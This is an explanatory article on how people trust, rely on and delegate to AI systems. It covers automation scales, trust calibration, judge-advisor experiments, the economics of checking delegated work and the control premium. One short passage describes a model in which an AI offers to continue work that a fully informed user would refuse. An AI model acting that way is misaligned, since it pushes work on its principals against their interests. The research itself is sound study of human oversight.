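# How people decide when to rely on AI recommendations and how they keep control when they delegate

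## Trust, reliance and delegation

People use AI systems to advise them on decisions and, increasingly, to make decisions for them. Researchers who study human reliance on AI examine how far people follow a system's output, how much of it they check, and which choices they keep for themselves. The field grew out of engineers' work on autopilots and factory controllers and psychologists' work on how people take advice. Researchers mainly ask why people spend effort watching work they have handed over, how they accept one part of a recommendation and leave the rest, and how to measure either behavior when nobody can directly see what a person thought of the advice.

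A bank might buy an AI system for consumer loans and delegate more to it each year. In the first year, a loan officer reads each application, sees whether the AI recommends approving it, and decides. In the second year, the AI decides, but the letters to applicants wait until evening, and until then the officer can open any file and overturn the decision. In the third year, the AI's decisions are final, the letters go out at once, and the officer gets a monthly report.

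The software could be identical in all three years. Only the officer's part has changed.

### Advice, delegation and control

In the first year the officer takes advice from the AI. In the second and third the officer delegates, which means handing the AI a task or decision to carry out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, with accountability for the outcome attached. A bad loan in the first year is the officer's mistake, but by the third year it is harder to say whose mistake it is.

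In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) treat delegating a whole task as different from taking advice, because the system may plan and act as well as recommend. They asked 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis. In written comments, people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person oversaw it or made the final decision. The situations were imagined, and the same people might be less careful when using a real agent under a heavy workload.

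Retained control is the power to check, change, reject or stop what the AI does. Monitoring is any effort to watch or check delegated work, while it is being done or afterward. Either can exist without the other. An officer in the second year who goes home without opening a file has kept control but done no monitoring, while one who studies the monthly report in the third year is monitoring decisions that nobody can now change. Tomašev and colleagues point out that monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. The officer might read every file, sample twenty on Fridays, or look only at loans above $50,000.

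Verification is the part of monitoring that tests whether a particular output is correct. Noticing that approvals have risen from 60% to 75% in a month is monitoring, and it might give the officer a good reason to look closer, but it does not show that any single loan was a mistake. Comparing the income on an application with the applicant's payslips is verification. Some tasks are much easier to verify than others. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end, and they argue for tighter limits on authority where an action is hard to undo. Loans are hard to verify and hard to undo. Payslips take minutes to check, but it takes years to find out whether the borrower will repay, and the lender has already paid out the money by then.

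The idea that control comes in degrees is much older than current AI. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-step scale of automation in the 1970s, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned it into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework splits a system's work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

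The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, describes the ten steps in plain terms. On the first step, the system offers no assistance. On steps two to four, it lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one, as in the bank's first year. On step five, it acts if the user approves. On step six, it acts unless the user vetoes in time, as in the second year. On step seven, it acts and then informs the user, roughly as in the third year. On the last three steps, it informs the user only on request, only if it determines that this is necessary, or not at all.

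Moving from approval to veto matters when an officer is off sick, because all of that day's letters then go out instead of being held. The FAA standard advises designers to let automation do no more than suggest a preferred action where uncertainty and risk are greater. If consumer loans count as risky, the bank should have stopped increasing automation after the first year. Critics of the scale object that it treats automation and human control as a trade-off, when a good design can sometimes increase both.

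### Why trust and reliance come apart

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave the definition of trust that much of the field still uses. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. The loan officer relies on the AI by acting on its recommendation or letting its decision go out, whatever the officer thinks of it.

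Lee and See tried to explain two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Earlier writers had called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Lee and See linked both to trust using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Circumstances often prevent an operator who trusts a machine and intends to use it from doing so. The operator may have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

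They also describe three aspects of well-placed trust. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. A loan officer who thinks the AI is better than it is overtrusts it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in the system's capability. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. For example, an officer with specific trust might accept the AI's judgment on salaried applicants but doubt it on the self-employed, or doubt it for a few weeks after the bank changes its lending rules.

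Recent data suggest that attitude and behaviour are only loosely linked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A distrustful user who checks a claim and finds it correct may then follow the advice, and a record of the final choice would not distinguish that user from a trusting one.

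Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied on AI although they did not much trust it. They considered teaching assistants the better source but seldom asked them for help because they feared looking incompetent. One student said of the AI, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students relied on AI much more for its availability and privacy than for its accuracy.

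Large surveys suggest that many people use AI tools they don't trust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) draws on a developer survey with more than 49,000 respondents. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% distrusted the tools but used them or planned to, because only 16% did neither. Low trust doesn't reliably lead people to check AI output either. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) covers a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 66% relied on AI output without evaluating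 its accuracy. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of their habits, and "using" a coding tool can mean anything from glancing at a suggestion to shipping it.

Time pressure can also make people rely on a system more without changing their opinion of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts relied on the AI more when time was short. Results from earlier experiments are mixed, and in some of them people under time pressure relied on automation less, so the effect probably depends on the task.

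The reverse case, in which people trust a system and still check its work, is just as common. The loan officer may think the AI is excellent and still check the ten largest loans every evening, because a single bad one would be so expensive. Measuring trust therefore can't substitute for measuring reliance, or vice versa. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, repeats an older warning against treating people's dependence on a system as a sign that it is trustworthy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, points out that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment.

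### Relying too much, too little and appropriately

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms apply to single decisions, so the same person can do both. For example, a loan officer might approve a loan that the AI should not have recommended, then turn down an applicant whom the AI had rightly cleared.

Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case. Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications with an AI that is right on 95 of them, and accepts every recommendation. The officer is also right 95 times, perhaps more often than with unaided judgment, but has overrelied on the AI in the other five cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this mere compliance, because the officer has not told good advice from bad. The ability to do so is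 called discrimination. This definition of appropriate reliance does not settle whether looking for the five errors would have been worth the officer's time.

Researchers disagree about the exact definition of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions in use. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Another ten followed a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues, which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person. The choice of definition matters most when the officer already wanted to approve, the AI recommended approving, and approving was right. This is appropriate reliance under the traditional view, but it doesn't count under the Schemmer view because the officer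 had no disagreement to resolve and may have ignored the AI. An experiment with mostly easy cases like this can therefore produce very good results under the traditional definition and leave almost nothing to measure under Schemmer's.

In practice, it can also be hard to check whether relying on an AI was the right decision. When a loan officer declines an applicant on an AI's recommendation, the bank almost never learns whether that person would have repaid, although it does see the losses from wrong approvals. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers, but these tend to be more clear-cut than the decisions people face at work.

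### The judge-advisor experiment

To find out what a person thought before seeing advice, researchers have to ask. In a judge-advisor experiment, a design from the 1990s, the participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. For example, a loan officer reads an application and marks it "decline", sees that the AI recommends approval, and then gives a final decision.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a typical recent study. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation. To check that they had read the explanation, the study had them pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used the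 same sequence with personal finance problems that had four or five possible answers.

Comparing people's answers before and after they see the advice distinguishes those who changed their answer from those who already agreed. It also shows when people switch from a right answer to a wrong one, which is the most worrying change. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants gave the two answers two weeks apart, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct first assessment at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

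A drawback of the two-step design is that it makes people answer before they see the AI's advice, which most software does not do. A loan officer usually opens a file with the AI's recommendation already on the screen, and some experiments copy this by showing the advice from the start. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step design and four showed advice from the start, with some doing both. Without a first answer, researchers can still count how often people accept wrong advice, but they cannot see whether anyone changed their mind.

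*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that seeing AI advice before or after answering made little difference when people had plenty of time. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster and overrelied on it more, but overall accuracy was similar. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher.

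In that comparison, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Judging from the transcripts, the AI's supposedly independent analysis seems to have drawn on those answers. If so, the two groups differed in the advice they received as well as in the order, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. In two-step experiments with a chatbot, researchers need to keep the chatbot from seeing participants' first answers.

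Order had a clearer effect in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a shopping experiment with 278 people. Participants rated four Amazon products three times each: after reading the product description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and after reading whichever of the two they hadn't yet seen. The AI summaries changed the ratings more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes had the larger effect on their ratings, so their own accounts were not a reliable guide to which source had influenced them more.

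Both orders are limited because the participant always makes the final decision, so they reproduce only the first of the bank's three years. To study delegation, researchers have to let people hand something over. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) did this in a small way by asking participants separately which AI advisor, if any, they would consult about a friend's situation and whether they would let one draft the reply. Participants who chose a draft would see it and could edit it before it was sent.

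## When checking a delegated decision is worth the effort

Checking a delegated decision takes time and usually finds no error. As a simple rule, a check is worth doing if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the value of the time it takes. That expected loss is the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would catch the error and by the loss that catching it would avoid.

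Suppose 2% of the loans a bank's AI approves are mistakes. An officer who compares the application with payslips catches half of these mistakes, and each one caught saves the bank $3,000. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $30 on average. It takes 20 minutes of an officer's time at $60 an hour, which costs $20, so the officer should do it. If the bank buys a better AI that is wrong on only 1% of approvals, the same check is worth $15, and the officer should stop checking because it still costs $20.

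The break-even error rate in this example is 1.33%. Below that rate, checking is not worth the effort, so an officer who checks less as the AI improves may be behaving sensibly. For a loan where a mistake would cost $30,000, the break-even rate is ten times lower, so checking remains worthwhile until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.13%.

A late check can prevent much less than the full loss. Catching a bad loan before the letter goes out saves the whole $3,000, while finding it in a monthly report may save nothing. The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the officer wrongly overturns 1% of sound approvals, and each costs the bank $500 in lost profit, the average value of a check falls by about $5, half of the $10 margin. The rule also doesn't count anything the officer would give up just to stay in charge.

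### What a check teaches

So far the officer has known the AI's error rate, but nobody knows the rate of a new system. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 4%. The average is 1.2%, which makes a check worth $18. Since a check costs $20, an officer who considers each loan separately would never check.

That policy could be expensive over the next 1,000 loans, because if the rate is really 4%, each check is worth $40 more than it costs. The officer could instead check 100 loans at random, at an expected net cost of $200, and continue checking only if at least one mistake turns up. The chance of finding a mistake is 87% if the AI is the bad one and 22% if it is the good one. Averaged over both possibilities, the information is worth about $4,700 over the following 1,000 loans. If only 20 loans were left to decide, it would be worth about $95, which is less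 than the $200 cost of the sample.

The officer can learn this way only if the checks reveal whether the AI was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* is a theoretical study of a supervisor who oversees a machine's recommendations on, for example, whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. Under some conditions, the supervisor never learns which of them is better and never stops regularly overruling the machine. Under others, the supervisor may come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. A bank has the same problem with applicants it turns down, because it can't see whether they would have repaid unless it lends to some of them.

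In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a strategy for using a system repeatedly. The user checks every round until the system has produced a set number of good results in a row, then checks only occasionally, and goes back to checking every round if a check finds a failure. With a safe system, a user who needs ten good results in a row and then checks 10% of the time makes about 19 checks over 100 rounds. Bashir and colleagues define trust as this reduction in monitoring, which is a behaviour, whereas Lee and See described trust as an attitude.

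Their model also includes developers, who can save money by building unsafe systems. Users and developers both copy whichever strategies are working best. Safe and widely used systems emerge when the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the extra cost of safety and occasional checks are not too burdensome for users. In this model, occasional checks therefore also make unsafe development less profitable. But each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, so the model leaves out those who would build safe systems until users checked less often and then switch to unsafe ones, which is the situation where occasional checks would matter most.

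### Monitoring costs in agency theory

Economists worked out much of this for delegation between people. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes a principal who hires an agent and gives that agent some authority to make decisions. The agent has their own interests. A manager, for example, may spend the owners' money on a nicer office. The paper divides the resulting "agency costs" into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees (bonding), and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

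On their account, additional monitoring is worthwhile as long as it saves more than it costs. Suppose the bank spends $20,000 a year on checking loans and still loses $30,000 to bad ones. If another $1,000 of checks would prevent only $600 of losses, the bank should accept the $30,000 loss, so bad loans alone do not show that anyone checked too little.

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" more broadly than most AI researchers do. They include budget restrictions, operating rules and pay policies as well as observation. A rule that the AI may not approve loans above $50,000 would count as monitoring even if nobody observed the AI's decisions.

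The theory needs some adjustment for AI. A manager gains from a nicer office, but may give it up if the owners are watching. The bank's AI gains nothing from a bad loan, and checking its work doesn't make it more careful. The vendor and the loan officer, however, do have their own interests. The bank wants careful checks, but the officer has to do them, and loses much less than the bank when a loan goes bad.

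### A model with a worker and an institution

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker with a single task. The worker chooses the probability d of handing the task to the AI and the effort s to put into verifying the AI's output, both between 0 and 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task from scratch.

The task can succeed in three ways. The worker does it and gets it right, the AI does it and gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then gets it right. The probability of success is therefore:

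p(d, s) = (1 − d) p_w + d p_a + d (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

Here p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI succeed on their own. The detection function, φ(s), is the chance that effort s reveals an error. It is zero at zero effort, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. In the paper's main example it is:

φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

The number α is the worker's verification reliability, or how good the worker is at finding the AI's errors. A second ability, execution efficiency (β), is how cheaply the worker can do the task without help. Doing the task costs the worker C_w = 5(1 − β), verifying costs s, and using the AI is free. The expected cost is:

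cost(d, s) = (1 − d) C_w + d [s + (1 − p_a) φ(s) C_w]

The last term is the cost of redoing the task after finding an error.

The worker and the institution value the result differently. In the default settings, the worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears the full cost of the effort. The institution gains 14, loses 12 and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The institution cannot choose d or s. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI 65%. Huang and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers to make the model's effects easy to see.

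For a worker with β = 0.5, the effort of doing the task reduces the payoff by 2.5. Working manually gives an average payoff of 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, while delegating without checking gives 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The AI fails more often, which lowers the average payoff by 1.4, but delegating saves 2.5 in effort.

Whether to check as well is a matter for the simple rule. Catching an error turns a certain failure into a 75% chance of success, which is worth 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 to the worker, less the 2.5 it costs to redo the task. The loss avoided is therefore 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so a check that caught every error would be worth 2.8, and a check with effort s is worth 2.8φ(s) at a cost of s. The worker should keep adding effort until the last bit only just pays for itself:

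2.8 × 2α/(1 + 2αs)² = 1

With α = 1, this gives s ≈ 0.68. (Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the best effort, but it does not fit their detection function, so solving the condition directly is safer.) The worker then catches 58% of the AI's errors, and the task succeeds 80% of the time. Subtracting 1.2 for verification and rework leaves the worker with 4.0.

| How the worker does the task (β = 0.5) | Task success | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
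|---|---|---|---|
| Manually | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegating, no checks | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegating, best level of checks (α = 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is good at finding errors picks the last row, which is also best for the institution. Now suppose α is 0.1. The first bit of effort adds only 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 to the worker's utility for every 1 it subtracts, and further effort adds less, so the worker rationally stops checking and picks the middle row. The worker's utility rises from 2.0 without AI to 3.1 with it, while the institution's falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

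This worker has judged the AI's accuracy correctly and isn't lazy, but the difference between success and failure is worth only 14 to the worker, compared with 26 to the institution. The 14 would have to rise to about 25 for the worker to go back to doing the task manually. Paying directly for verification effort would lead some workers to check. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, which lowers the reliability at which checking begins from about 0.18 to 0.14, so someone at 0.1 would still not check.

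### Why behaviour jumps

In this model, a tiny improvement in the AI's ability can switch the worker from doing everything manually to delegating everything, because the worker's utility is linear in d, the share of the time they delegate. If delegating is worth 3.1 and manual work 3.0, delegating half the time is worth 3.05, which is less than always delegating, so the worker never has a reason to mix the two.

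For a worker with α = 0.1, the tipping point is β = 0.72. At that point, manual work and unchecked delegation are each worth 3.1 to the worker, but the institution gets 7.1 from manual work and 4.9 from unchecked delegation. Two workers with almost identical skills can therefore choose differently and be worth very different amounts to the same employer.

At β = 0.5, workers already delegate everything, and the effort they spend on checking grows smoothly from zero as α rises past 0.18. Checking effort jumps only for more efficient workers, who switch directly from manual work to delegation with substantial checking.

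Some of these jumps reduce the institution's utility. When the verification reliability of a worker with β = 0.75 rises just past 0.25, delegation becomes attractive and the worker switches to it. Task success then falls from 75% to about 71%, and the institution's utility falls from 7.1 to 6.2. A better AI can have a similar effect. At β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the worker does the task manually when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates the task without checking, and the institution's utility drops from 7.2 to 6.2.

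Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Delegation and Oversight*, derives the same all-or-nothing choice from a different model, in which the AI can observe how reliable it is on the task but the user cannot. The AI either stops or offers to continue. Its choice depends on the quality of the work but not on what the user loses by handing the work over, so it sometimes offers to continue when a fully informed user would refuse. The user has to judge all offers to continue together. Because the payoff is again linear in the share of work delegated, the user delegates either nothing or as much as the product allows.

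The sharpness of the jump depends on that straight line. Huang and colleagues also tried a version with an added penalty that grows as the worker relies more on the AI. With the penalty they chose, the jump becomes a steep but gradual decline. At α = 0.1, the worker delegates all the work when β is 0.68, half at 0.70 and none at 0.72. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty also smooths the results, because the worker delegates some tasks and keeps others. A bank could therefore see a gradual trend in its monthly figures even if every officer switched abruptly on each kind of loan.

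Huang and colleagues showed how to fit the model to data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, but did not test whether real workers behave as it predicts. The clinician got all 14 findings right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. According to the model, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better without the AI. But the experiment had assigned the clinician to use the AI, so the clinician made no choice that could be compared with this prediction. The fit also leaves out cases in which the AI was right but the clinician was wrong, about 4.9% of the total, because workers in the model never raise false alarms.

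### Experiments on costs and rewards

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early test of the cost-benefit account, used mazes. Earlier experiments had found that showing people an AI's explanation did not make them less likely to accept its mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people had skipped the explanations because reading them was about as much work as doing the task.

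In five studies, 731 online participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Tracing the path was much easier than solving a large maze.

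In the first study, 340 people worked on easy (10 × 10), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50) mazes. Without a drawn path, they accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. The drawn path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on hard ones by 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). These figures appear to be coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. The second study replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance was higher than with the drawn path and no lower than with no explanation.

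The third study made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in that condition, though it had only 15 participants. People don't seem to follow an AI when they can plainly see it is wrong.

Harder mazes could increase overreliance even if people never weighed the effort of checking against the reward, since someone who tries to check and fails may fall back on the AI's answer. The fourth study is better evidence that people choose whether to check, because the mazes stayed equally hard and only the reward changed. It paid 114 people one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, a perfect check is worth an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower bonus and 10 cents at the higher one. Overreliance was 0.93 lower with the higher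 bonus, on the same kind of scale (0.41 to 1.46).

The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and one with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer changed after each choice until it settled. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on easy ones. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents on medium mazes and five cents on easy ones. Because of that difference, the second comparison mixes the difficulty of the maze with the value of a credit.

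Vasconcelos and colleagues inferred how much people checked from which wrong answers they accepted. Each person in the hard condition of the first study saw only three wrong suggestions. The drawn path was also an unusually good explanation because it showed conclusively whether the AI was right. An explanation of a loan decision can't do this because nobody yet knows whether the borrower will repay.

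More recent experiments also find that rewards matter, but some of their results are hard to explain as a response to costs and benefits. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy had the effects that the cost-benefit account predicts: they relied less on AI advice, gave better answers, and were somewhat more willing to admit that they did not know. This increase in admissions was about the same with and without AI advice. But having the advice available nearly eliminated such admissions, even with a payment on every question.

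*The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave people a chatbot and a choice of fact-checking tools, and 87% used at least one. Participants agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when its information was wrong. Warmth doesn't make checking harder or mistakes more serious, so the simple rule can explain this result only if warmth made people think the chatbot was less likely to be wrong.

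Counting checks is not enough. In the same experiment, some participants who consulted other sources kept relying on the chatbot, and some used the chatbot itself to verify. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey study, has separate measures for whether people verify AI output and how many sources they consult when they do. Both are useful, but a person can consult five sources that all repeat the same error.

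### Whether people know what the rule requires

To apply the rule, a person needs to know the AI's error rate, their own chance of catching an error, and the stakes. Huang and colleagues examine what happens when a worker is wrong about the AI's error rate. The worker chooses based on the success rate they believe the AI has, but the results depend on its actual success rate, which stays at 65%.

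Suppose a worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true rate is 65%. Delegating without checks then appears to be worth 3.8, compared with 3.5 for manual work, so the worker delegates. Its actual value is only 3.1, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 4.9. The same five-point mistake has little effect on a worker with β = 0.5 and α = 1, who checks slightly less and sees task success fall from 80% to 79%. Mistaken beliefs cause large losses mainly when they push someone across a tipping point.

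Underestimating the AI can even help the institution. A worker with β = 0.65 and α = 0.1 who thinks the AI succeeds only 60% of the time will do the task manually. This leaves the worker about 0.35 worse off than delegating would, but the institution gets 7.0 instead of 4.9. Workers who are good at checking may, out of the same pessimism, not use an AI that would have benefited everyone. In all of these cases the belief stays fixed, so the worker never learns from the AI's mistakes.

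An average error rate is a crude guide to whether a particular answer is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing users how uncertain a language model was. People who saw the uncertainty of the output did less outside checking when the model was right than when it was wrong, so more of their effort went to the answers that needed it. People who saw uncertainty about relations reported relying on the AI more than those who saw no uncertainty (0.743 against 0.675 on the study's measure). One person in this second group did not verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Giving people more information about errors can therefore reduce checking without directing it any better.

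There is less evidence on whether people know how good they are at catching errors. The participants who used a chatbot to verify its own answers probably overestimated the value of their checks. Huang and colleagues did not model this mistake, but its effect can be calculated from their formulas. A worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 who believes that α is 1 will delegate, check a good deal, and expect to catch 61% of the AI's errors, but will catch only 14%. The worker ends up with 2.8 instead of the 3.5 from manual work, and the institution with 5.6 instead of 7.2. Workers who overestimate their own checking can therefore delegate too much even when they judge the AI correctly and check diligently.

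The stakes are the easiest of the three for an experimenter to control, because the experimenter sets the bonus and tells participants its size. At work, the stakes can be much less clear. The loan officer knows the size of the loan but may not know how much the bank would recover if the borrower defaulted, or whether anyone would trace the loss back to the officer years later. An officer who expects no blame has little reason to check, even if the check would be worth the extra 20 minutes to the bank.

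## Why people keep control even at a cost

Suppose the bank's AI gets 95% of loan decisions right and the officer gets 90% right. Deciding also takes the officer's time, so under the cost-benefit rule the officer should let the AI decide. Many officers would still want to make the decisions themselves.

An officer might doubt that the AI is right 95% of the time, or might overestimate their own accuracy at 97%. An officer might also expect to be held responsible for a bad loan even if the AI approved it. Or the officer may accept slightly worse results in order to be the one who decides.

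All four reasons lead to the same behaviour, so a researcher cannot identify the reason just by counting the decisions people keep. If the officer doubts the AI, credible evidence of its record should increase delegation. To detect overconfidence, a researcher can ask officers how accurate they think they are. If an officer's choices would make sense if that estimate were correct, overconfidence is enough to explain them. If accountability is the reason, the officer should delegate more once the bank promises not to blame anyone for the AI's errors, even though nobody's accuracy has changed. An officer who knows their own error rate and the AI's, faces no blame and still gives up money to decide seems to value choice for its own sake.

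Researchers reach that last explanation by ruling out the others, so they will mistake any reason they overlook for a love of choosing.

### The control premium

The control premium is the expected reward people give up to make a decision themselves. The idea is usually credited to *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014). In its experiment, participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated the chances of each. Someone who thinks their own chance is 60% and the partner's is 70% should bet on the partner to maximize expected earnings, even if both estimates are wrong. Based on their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of expected earnings to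 keep control.

Overconfidence cannot explain this gap, because Owens and colleagues compared people's choices with their own beliefs. A 2012 draft of *The Control Premium* also reports a wider gap. Participants were 20% more likely to choose to control their own payoff than people who maximise their earnings and have accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained some of this difference, but 34% of it could be explained only by the control premium.

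The partner in that experiment was a person, but *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used an algorithm instead. Fifty people, with an average age of 25, completed the study in London. In the first part, they saw two geometric shapes on each of 120 trials and picked the one they thought was better. In half the trials, a correct pick won £10 and a wrong one won nothing. In the other half, a correct pick lost nothing and a wrong one lost £10. The experimenters asked participants to discover the rules, if any, that made some shapes better. There were none, and everyone was right exactly half the time. A participant's own pick was therefore worth £5 on average when there was money to win and −£5 when there was money to lose.

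In the second part, participants could pick a shape themselves or let an "artificial advisor", which they knew was an algorithm, pick for them. Each trial had a different advisor, with a stated success rate and a fee that the participant paid only if the advisor was right. For a £10 prize, an advisor with a 90% success rate and a £5 fee was worth 0.9 × (£10 − £5) = £4.50, so a participant who cared only about money would turn it down. With a £2 fee, the advisor was worth £7.20, and the same participant would accept it. (The paper's example gives £4 for the first advisor because it subtracts the whole fee, although participants paid the fee only when the advisor was right.) Delegating was the better choice on half of the trials. Participants saw no results in this part, and their pay depended on the average of ten randomly chosen trials.

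Participants delegated on about 29% of trials. When delegating was better, they kept the choice 47% of the time with gains at stake and 48% with losses. When keeping the choice was better, they delegated about 5% of the time.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured this preference in money by estimating how much an advisor's pick had to be worth before each person would delegate half the time. For gains, the average was £8.15, compared with £5 for the participant's own pick, so the control premium was £3.15. For losses, the average was −£0.82, compared with −£5 for the participant's own pick, a premium of £4.18. People actually lost much less, about 70p per trial, because a preference for control costs money only when the advisor is better but not by enough to overcome the preference.

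These premiums partly reflect overconfidence. At the end of the study, participants estimated, on average, that they could pick the right shape 56.7% of the time. Someone who believes this values their own pick at £5.67, so they wouldn't think they were losing money by refusing an advisor worth £5.50. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore subtracted the value each person placed on their own pick. The premium fell to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses, so overconfidence explained about a fifth of the original premium for gains and a sixth of the original premium for losses. The estimates also accounted for each person's attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured with a separate set of gambles.

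Accountability hardly applies here, because participants were playing only for their own money. Doubt about the advisors is harder to rule out. The stated success rates were accurate, but participants never saw an advisor succeed, so someone who read "90%" and privately assumed 75% would look just like someone giving up money to keep control. Participants were also asked about accuracy only once, at the end, but they decided whether to delegate while looking at a particular pair of shapes. They may have felt surer about some pairs than their overall estimate suggests.

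Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew they were losing money by keeping control. On average, participants judged quite accurately how well they had delegated. But each person's judgment was only loosely related to their actual performance, with correlations of 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, so many participants may not have known what control was costing them.

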